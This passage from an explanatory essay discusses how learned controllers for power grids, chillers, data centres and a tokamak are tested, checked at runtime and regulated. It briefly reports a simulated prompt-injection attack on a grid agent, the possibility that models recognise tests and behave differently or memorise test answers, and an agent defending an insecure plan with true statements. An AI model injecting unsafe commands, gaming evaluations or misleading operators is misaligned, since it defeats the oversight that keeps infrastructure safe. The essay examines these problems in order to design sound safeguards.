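Rafy tried the check on a 14-bus grid in the DC approximation. The trials imitated an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document that the agent reads. A random program, rather than a language model, proposed the commands, with an 84% chance of choosing an unsafe one. In 500 trials it proposed 421 unsafe commands. A check of the format alone let all of them through, and a filter that looked for suspicious text let through 210. TwinGridShield released none, and its calculation typically took 0.18 ms.

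The zero mainly shows that the program works as its designer intended. The same equations, state and line ratings were used both to define unsafe commands and to block them, so a correctly written check could not have missed any, however many trials were run. Rafy therefore ran a second experiment in which the check's data were wrong. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the check released.

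| Size of the error | Demand at each bus wrong by up to this much | Every line's true limit lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand did less harm, partly because an overestimate at one bus can offset an underestimate at another. The errors in the line limits were all in the same direction. If a line can carry only 80 MW and the check's file lists its limit as 100 MW, the check will release a command that puts 90 MW on it.

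This weakness affects any check that relies on a simulator, because the check shares the simulator's errors. The problem is worse if the developers trained the controller in the same simulator, since the check then repeats the prediction that led the controller to choose the command. A safety margin helps. If the listed limits could be 20% too high, the check can block any command that would put more than 80 MW on a line listed at 100 MW, although it will also block some harmless commands. Developers can also give the check its own measurements and a separately maintained list of limits.

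*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes two layers of this kind at Google. The cloud-based controller first checks its commands against constraints set by the operators, and the control system at the data centre then checks them against its own. The second layer catches an error in the first only if the two sets of constraints don't share that error.

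### What happens after a block

A blocked command leaves the plant without an instruction, so the fallback needs testing as much as the check does. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) shows why. In the Grid2Op simulator, a check simulated each command one step ahead and replaced it with no action if it would have loaded any line above 98% of its limit. The table gives averages over 20 runs on a 14-bus grid, each starting with a line outage and lasting up to 200 steps.

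| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Commands blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy, no check | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Single policy with check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The check helped the single policy survive three times as long, but lines still reached an average peak loading of 114%. A likely reason is that the fallback, doing nothing, leaves a line overloaded if an outage has already overloaded it. A check that looks only one step ahead can also miss problems that build up slowly. The two-level controller, in which a learned policy chose from a small set of switching actions, rarely needed the check. A high number of blocked commands is therefore a warning sign even when no limit is broken.

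Malik also tried the controllers on a larger grid without retraining them. There, the single policy without a check also survived all 200 steps, with a peak loading of 88%, compared with 87% for the full system. The test was too easy to show whether the check made a difference.

PACMAN uses a similar fallback. If an essential reading is faulty, the affected controller sends no command, and if two controllers give conflicting orders to the same equipment, PACMAN carries out neither. It also keeps every command between fixed minimum and maximum values. Rothstein and colleagues concede that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that future versions could shut the plasma down safely instead.

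*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes a system for data centres that replaces an unsafe command with the nearest permitted one. This keeps the plant under control, but that command will often lie exactly on a limit, where any error in the limit becomes a violation.

The chiller trials had a better fallback, because the old rule-based controller, which had run the plant before, was still in place. It took over automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Trane and the developers could also switch the learned controller off by hand, and an operator had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume. A tester can rehearse the handover by cutting off the learned controller at difficult moments, such as midway through a large change, and checking that this causes no sudden jump.

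### Control within narrow bounds

At this stage the model's commands reach the plant without a person selecting them. Developers limit the possible harm by restricting which equipment the model controls, how large its commands can be, or both. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot, begun in 2021, in which a learned model controlled only one setting, the amount of air supplied to data centres in one region. The existing limits on temperature and humidity stayed in place. Over about two years, the model cut the energy used by the supply fans by 20% and water use by 4%, and Meta then began to extend it to other data centres.

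PACMAN's tearing-mode controller scales its response to the predicted probability of a tearing mode, a type of plasma instability. DIII-D has six gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves. When the probability passes 10%, the controller turns one gyrotron toward the region where it can suppress the instability. It turns a second at 20%, and so on, so a false alarm at just over 10% redirects only one of the six. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports that the model gave about 200 ms of warning in one experiment, whereas conventional controllers detect a tearing mode only after it has started. Rothstein and colleagues chose successful experiments to illustrate the framework, so the results show that it can work, but not how often it fails.

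The chiller trials are more useful for judging performance, because the old and new controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and found energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. They left out the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's actions would not affect the other's results. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing energy use, but a safety tester should keep those hours, since faults in the handover would appear then.

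The learned controller had to respect 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on the plant's readings. It could guarantee the constraints on commands, such as keeping a chiller's temperature setting between 40 and 52°F, by proposing only commands that met them. The constraints on readings depended on predictions, for example that the water would stay below 45°F for the next 15 minutes. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and the controller added their standard deviation to their average as a margin. If they predicted 44.2°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the total was 44.7°F and the command passed. With a standard deviation of 1°F, the total was 45.2°F and the controller discarded the command.

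These networks also chose the commands, so an error that all ten shared would have affected both the choice and the check. The building's own control system was a more independent safeguard because it tested each command again and could change it. The learned controller broke the constraints on readings about as often as the old one did.

Writing the constraints took much of the effort. Facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list them all in advance. Some constraints conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. Others were so strict that the old controller broke them as well. Comparing the two controllers' decisions helped the team find and relax these constraints. After each relaxation, a tester should repeat the earlier stages for the commands that the new limits allow.

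### Widening control

Google first restricted its direct controller to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings. Gamble and Gao report that efficiency was 12% better at launch than before AI control, and about 30% better nine months later. They attribute the rise to additional data. But they compared efficiency with past performance, not with another controller running on alternate days, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the improvement.

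The chiller trials are better designed but more limited in scope. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes them as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Both took place between the warmer and cooler seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment ran close to its maximum. A utility or building owner who extends control from autumn to midsummer is therefore using the controller where it has less room for error and there is less evidence that it works.

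New software needs the same caution. Installing the first model in PACMAN took months, but the second took only a couple of days, and Rothstein looks forward to retraining a model and trying the new version a week later. That speed is an advantage on a research device, but on a power grid each retrained model would have to go back through replay, shadow mode and the hardware test. The operator can largely automate these steps.

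### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 3,000 clean trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 1 in 630, and the tester would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. The two-level controller in Malik's outage test survived all 20 runs, so its true failure rate in such runs could be as high as 14%.

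Trials count as evidence only if they could have ended in failure. In 79 of the 500 attacked trials of TwinGridShield, the random program proposed a safe command, so the check had no unsafe command to catch.

The unit also matters, because controllers issue commands at different speeds. A controller that acts every five minutes gives about 105,000 commands a year. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, it would give about 105 dangerous commands a year. At PACMAN's usual speed, the same rate would produce one every 20 seconds.

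Successive commands are also far from independent, because the weather, the equipment and the demand change little in five minutes. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, with energy savings of 14% to 21% and no violations of safety or operating limits. If every hour were an independent trial, the bound would be 0.15% per hour. But if only separate days are independent, 2,000 hours provide about 83 trials, and the bound is about 3.5% per day, which would allow a violation about every four weeks.

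Rare events weaken the evidence further. Suppose a serious fault occurs on a grid in one hour out of 1,000, and a controller mishandles half of all faults but never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is only 1 in 2,000 hours. In 3,000 hours it will meet about three faults, and it has a 22% chance of finishing without a failure. Even if it handles all three correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate during faults is 63%. Testers should therefore calculate a separate bound for each type of fault. For faults too rare to wait for and too dangerous to cause, most of the evidence has to come from simulators and recorded disturbances.

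The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but plants and models change. The chiller team retrained their model every day, so the controller at the end of a trial differed from the one at the start. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt and minerals build up, and regain it when cleaned. Sensors drift, and the software that carried out the commands changed several times during the trials.

Even an improvement to the plant can cause a learned controller to fail. At one point, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, whose reading was not allowed to exceed 45°F. The learned controller had learned this difference from data, so it set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F on the main sensor and saved energy. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F, 2°F over the limit, until the model had learned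 from new data. Months of successful trials before the recalibration would not prevent this. An operator can guard against it by switching to the conventional controller whenever someone recalibrates a sensor, replaces equipment or updates the software, and switching back only after the learned controller has passed the relevant tests again.

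## Whether passing such tests should be a condition of control

Making a learned model pass a test before each extension of its control is good engineering practice, but few laws require it. People disagree about whether laws should, and about whether a required test would have to show that the model can predict what its commands will cause or only that the plant stays safe while the model runs it.

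### What the EU's AI Act will require

The most detailed binding rules are in the European Union's AI Act. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used in managing and operating road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

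The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider, usually the developer, to test the system before selling it or putting it into service. The provider must set the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, and the tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. The article does not specify a metric or a threshold. A provider of a grid controller could choose the share of commands whose effects the model predicts with the right sign, or the average error on held-out data. A model that has learned the wrong causes can pass a test of average error, though an authority might object that this metric does not suit the system's purpose.

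A related rule in the European Commission's *Article 15* covers robustness, which a provider may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. This feedback rule comes closest to a causal requirement, because a controller that learns from its own logs has the same problem as an analyst who learns from the operators' logs. But the provider only has to limit the bias, even if the model cannot predict the effects of its commands. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

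Providers of infrastructure systems will also mostly assess their own products. Of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor.

Whether the Act covers a grid controller depends on whether the controller counts as a "safety component". The amended definition covers components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) focus on the first type. They require the system to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, and they exclude systems that only inform, support or optimise. The table shows how the Commission's companion page, *Critical Infrastructure*, classifies some examples.

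| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | No |
| Adjusting traffic lights in response to traffic | Yes |
| Forecasting electricity demand | No |
| Warning a control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, where an error could affect stability | No |

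The first two rows are hard to tell apart. None of the electricity examples is a program that dispatches generators or switches lines by itself, which is the most relevant case here. A controller that minimises the cost of dispatch is meant to optimise, so it falls outside the first half of the definition. But if one of its commands could black out a hospital, the controller seems to fall within the second half. The draft guidelines, which predate the amendment, leave this question open.

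According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft treats a system as high-risk only if a government has also designated the company using it as a "critical entity". The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one utility and unregulated at another.

Systems in use before December 2027 are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider has put one unit of a model into service by then, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties. This gives developers a reason to deploy early. The chiller controllers in the previous section were retrained on new data every day, and the regulation does not specify whether new weights in an unchanged network count as a new design.

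### Guidance and standards elsewhere

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the American agency CISA, issued voluntary advice on AI in industrial control, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. For other uses, they recommend much the same stages as those in the previous section. Operators should start on test equipment, move to realistic systems with real control hardware, and put the AI into production only after "sufficient" testing, though the agencies let operators decide how much is sufficient. Operators should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation and limit active control without a person in the loop.

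In North America, NERC writes the mandatory reliability standards for the bulk power grid. Its security standards mostly predate generative AI and do not mention it, according to Tom Alrich's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* (Energy Central, 2026). They cover systems that can affect the grid within 15 minutes, so a model that only advises an operator falls outside them. NERC published a non-binding white paper on AI in real-time operations in 2024. By contrast, a person must pass a NERC certification exam before running the bulk grid in real time.

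The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published non-binding joint principles on AI in 2024. The principles start from established safety engineering and call for more scrutiny where a failure would do more harm or the system acts with more autonomy.

For conventional safety equipment, engineers use IEC 61508, an international standard with four safety integrity levels. The table shows the rate of dangerous failures that each level allows in continuous use. The last column shows how long equipment would have to run without a dangerous failure to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, using the 3/*n* rule from the previous section.

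| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

Nobody can run most of these trials, so for software the standard relies on how engineers specify, write and check the code. This approach is hard to apply to a model whose behaviour is learned from data. The standard's 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at any safety level above the lowest. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that sets no requirements, sorts AI components by whether existing safety standards can cover them as they are, with extra measures, or not at all. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure needs, and that current AI standards mostly concern office computing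 rather than industrial control.

These rules and standards call for evidence of safe performance, which a tester may supply partly through causal tests, but not for evidence that a model has learned causes or physics. The agencies also encourage tools that explain a model's decisions, but consider it an open question whether such tools are good enough for industrial control. Even a faithful explanation would not be enough to show that a decision is safe. A tool could correctly show that the model fitted to the operators' logs cut local generation to relieve the line, and the line would still overload.

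An operator can write a test into its contract with the supplier without waiting for the law to require one. The agencies recommend other clauses, including one that requires the supplier to tell customers if it discovers that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate actions, and one that lets the operator switch AI features off.

### The case for a gate

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research lab for the safety of robots and other physical AI, start from the point that physical actions are hard to undo. A software company can restore yesterday's version of a database, but nobody can do the same for a burnt-out transformer or an injured worker. The argument is weaker for commands that are easy to reverse, such as a small change in a generator's output, which an operator can undo within minutes. A sensible test requirement would therefore be stricter for commands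 that could destroy equipment or start cascading failures.

A second argument is that reading what a model writes is a poor way to find its errors. For example, the agent that proposed 90 and 60 MW for the three-bus network defended an insecure plan with true statements. A written exam would also not catch models that, as Alt and colleagues note, can identify a risk in the abstract and still fail to act safely in a concrete situation.

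The third argument applies to models that produce numbers. Such a model can predict past data without error and still get the effect of an action backwards, as seen in the operators' logs. In live operation, the mistake may not appear until the controller tries to relieve an overload. Ghosh's acceptance test is designed for this problem. It checks the predicted consequence of every action the model proposes, and the model must pass before it is given control.

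These arguments justify testing before control. They do not settle whether the test should examine the model or the whole installation around it.

### Controllers that know nothing

People trust thermostats to control heating, even though a thermostat has no model of why a room gets warmer. Suppose one turns a heater on below 20°C and off above 21°C. If the heater warms the room by at most 0.1°C a minute and the sensor lags by five minutes, the heater can push the room at most 0.5°C past 21°C. An engineer can calculate this limit on paper without testing what the thermostat understands.

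The calculation depends on causal knowledge, but the engineer supplies it. The engineer has to know that the heater warms the room, how fast it does so and how late the reading arrives. If an installer connected the same thermostat to an air conditioner, the air conditioner would run when the room was cold, and the thermostat could not detect the mistake.

Richens and Everitt's theorem is consistent with this because it applies only to agents that make good decisions after every local change in their environment. A thermostat does not meet that condition and does not need to. Safe control within a fixed, analysed range requires somebody to know the causes, but that person can be the designer. A controller that has to cope with conditions nobody analysed can't rely on the designer's knowledge.

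A fair rule would therefore exempt any controller, learned or not, whose behaviour engineers have analysed over its whole range of use. Some small neural networks come close, such as those for which Venzke and colleagues calculated the exact worst violation with every line in service. No one can analyse a large language model this way.

Alrich argues that AI agents should never control the bulk grid, though they may advise people who do. He reasons that an expert system consists of if-then rules that someone can read, whereas a language model is a black box that nobody can audit or reliably fix. The point about auditing is sound, but he also writes that the grid needs "100% certainty" that an agent will never create a false emergency, and no existing equipment meets that standard. Readable rules help only if someone analyzes them. The solar plants that cut their output near Odessa in 2021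 ran on conventional, readable settings, but few companies had simulated beforehand how the plants would respond to a fault.

### Whether a runtime check makes understanding irrelevant

If a separate program blocks every dangerous command, the model's reasons for proposing one may not matter. This objection to requiring the tests is right only if the program has correct data, uses the right physics and looks far enough ahead, and a safe fallback is always available. When all four conditions hold, a model that misunderstands the plant wastes energy or money but does not break limits.

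When one of the conditions fails, the quality of the model matters again. Let *q* be the share of proposed commands that are unsafe and *m* the share of unsafe commands that the check misses. The share of proposed commands that are both unsafe and released is then

*q* × *m*

In Rafy's experiment, the check missed 16.9% of unsafe commands when every line's true limit was 10% lower than the limit on file. If a controller proposed an unsafe command 1% of the time, the unsafe commands missed by the check would make up 0.17% of all proposals, or about 180 a year at one command every five minutes. The random program in the experiment proposed unsafe commands 84% of the time, so the check would miss about 15,000 a year at the same pace.

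The calculation assumes that the check misses the same share of errors from every controller. If the developers trained the controller with the same wrong limits that the check uses, the check will tend to miss the controller's mistakes. In the worst case *m* rises to 100%, and the better controller releases about 1,050 unsafe commands a year. A regulator who accepts a runtime check in place of a test of the model should therefore ask whether the two share any data, equations or training simulator.

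*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) proposes a stronger version of the same idea. Dalrymple leads a £59 million research programme on it at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Experts would write a grid's safety requirements as mathematical conditions, such as a minimum voltage or a minimum number of minutes of backup power. The AI would have to prove that its application meets these conditions, and a separate program would check the proof before anyone deployed the application. Monitoring after deployment would detect when the real grid departed from the assumptions behind the proof.

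Dalrymple considers testing alone "fundamentally inadequate" for infrastructure. Tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations and may miss, for example, a transformer overheating in a heatwave just as clouds reduce solar output. Repairs after a failed test can also cause new failures. For example, a rule that forbids a controller to shut down a power plant when demand is high may block an emergency shutdown. Dalrymple also writes that tests cannot provide quantitative guarantees. This goes too far, because random trials put a bound on the failure rate, although only for the conditions in the trials.

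A proof about a grid is only as reliable as the model of the grid it uses. In 1996, engineers could have correctly proved that the standard model of the western American grid was stable, and the real grid would still have collapsed. Dalrymple accepts this limit, so the proposal includes monitoring. But the 1996 grid broke up 75 seconds after the first generator tripped, so a monitor would have had to detect the mismatch between the model and the grid and hand control to a safer system within about a minute. In mid-2025, the programme was still developing the mathematical languages it needed.

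### Training for the test

Once a test becomes a condition of sale, developers have a reason to train for it. This does no harm if the test covers everything the operator cares about, because a model that predicts the right effect for every command at a plant is what the operator wanted. But if a published test covers only a few cases, a model could pass by memorizing the answers. Suppose the test asks how raising local generation by 10 MW affects line 1–3, always with the same equipment. A model could learn to answer "minus 6.7 MW", then give the same answer after a utility has doubled the line's reactance and the true effect is minus 5 MW.

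A regulator can reduce the problem by generating new cases for each test, as Trashchenkov's benchmark does with a secret random seed. It also helps if someone other than the supplier chooses the cases. The EU's rule is weak here because the provider selects the metrics, sets the thresholds and usually assesses the result.

A model might also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Alt and colleagues expect this to become a problem for advanced robots, because language models already show some awareness of being evaluated and a simulated world may look simulated. They do not report a case of a robot or grid controller doing this. A tester can still check for it with little effort by comparing the model's commands in shadow mode, where the readings come from the real plant, with its commands for the same conditions in the simulator. A systematic difference would need an explanation,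 whether the cause is recognition of the test or an ordinary error in the simulator.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying the use of AI until it passes such tests can also cause harm. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, operators ran out of time because they had to switch on equipment by hand to lower the voltage. According to Dalrymple, the blackout caused at least eight deaths and billions of euros in damage, and an AI system could respond to the warning signs of such an event within milliseconds. Even without a blackout, British grid operators spend more than £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand, partly because they do not know how close the grid is to a blackout and so keep large safety margins.

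Whether another year of testing is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose delaying a controller by a year would lose €50 million in savings, and a blackout would cost €2 billion. If the extra tests reduce the chance of a blackout by half a percentage point a year over ten years of use, they avoid an expected loss of €100 million, which is more than the delay costs. If they reduce it by only a tenth of a point a year, they avoid €20 million, which is less than the delay costs. Extra tests that only repeat easy ones could well have an effect this small.

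Even when a control room is overstretched, it can still make sense to require a model to pass the tests before it takes control. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Operators can also use the model's advice while testing continues. This doesn't work where events move too fast for a person to respond, as in a fusion device, or where checking the advice takes more effort than it saves, as Google's data centre operators found.

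The people and equipment that a new controller would replace also fail, so the standard for the controller should start from their performance. A regulator who demands perfection from the new system keeps the old one in place, regardless of how often the old one fails.

### Judging driverless cars by their record

Driverless cars are the best example of judging a learned controller by results. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used actual crashes on public roads, and no grid controller has a comparable record.

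A system with a good average safety record can still have a dangerous fault that the average doesn't reveal. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but several of its cars then drive into a construction closure on a freeway. No one is hurt, but the state responds by barring the fleet from freeways.

Such a ban would be consistent with the crash figures. For every 1,000 injury crashes human drivers would have had, the fleet had 200. Five more crashes at construction sites would lower the reduction only from 80% to 79.5%. An average over millions of miles doesn't show how the cars handle a rare situation, and near misses aren't counted as crashes. The state would be acting before anyone was hurt, which is reasonable when road workers are standing in the closure. The ban might also lead to some injuries, since some passengers would travel with human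 drivers instead. To estimate how many, the state would need the cars' injury rate on freeways alone.

Grid operators cannot collect evidence on this scale. Road crashes are frequent enough to count, most harm only a few people, and millions of human drivers provide a comparison. A national grid has one control room and may go decades without a blackout. Dalrymple notes that nuclear standards often require less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. Showing this from results alone would take about 30,000 plant-years without a failure.

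### Three designs applied to four faults

A rule could make control conditional on a test of knowledge, a test of the whole system, or a growing record of safe operation. Ghosh's acceptance test is a test of knowledge. So is the main deployment criterion at the two chiller plants, a criterion that compared the model's predicted effects with those engineers expected. IEC 61508 tests the whole system, because it covers a safety function from sensor to actuator, including any fallback. Google and Meta relied on a growing record of safe operation, starting with a narrow range or a single setting and then widening control.

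Four faults on the three-bus network show how the designs differ. The first three appeared in earlier sections.

| Fault | Test of knowledge | Test of the whole system | Permission that widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the wrong sign for the effect of local generation | Finds it | Finds it if demand rises enough for the controller to act | Finds it after a small wrong move |
| Readings arrive two periods late | Misses it | Finds it if the test uses the real hardware | Finds it through small swings |
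| A worn valve limits a generator to 74 MW | Misses it | Misses it unless the real generator takes part | Finds it when commands first exceed 74 MW |
| The controller mishandles a rare double outage | Finds it if the tester asks about that outage | Finds it if the simulator includes that outage | May miss it for years |

The late readings show why a model's knowledge is not enough. The controller for line 1–3 has the right figure for the effect of its commands, but it causes growing swings because it acts on old data. Narrow limits on each command would keep these swings small. If a command could change local generation by at most 3 MW, which moves the flow by 2 MW, the controller would still overshoot, but the swings would settle at 4 MW either side of the 90 MW target. The operator could then see the fault in the readings while the line stayed below its limit of 100 MW.

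A test of knowledge gives the most protection in rare outages, where a growing track record gives the least. A language model's advantage on unfamiliar problems could also matter in these outages, if the tester can show that it applies to the plant in question.

The test of the whole system makes the best legal condition of the three. It applies equally to a thermostat and a neural network, takes a sound runtime check into account, and measures what the public cares about. It is weakest for conditions that nobody can stage or simulate well, so for those the regulator should also require evidence that the model, or whatever program checks its commands, correctly predicts the effects of actions. A controller that passes would still begin with small, reversible commands, because some faults, such as the worn valve, appear only on the real equipment.

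The permission also needs terms for withdrawing it, in whole or in part. A grid regulator could stop a controller from switching lines but still let it schedule batteries, provided the operator had tested the two functions separately. The regulator and the operator should agree on the triggers for withdrawal, such as a breached limit, a rise in blocked commands or a retrained model, before the controller goes live. After an incident, the operator may be under pressure to keep the savings from the controller, and the people who used to do the job by hand may be out of practice or gone.
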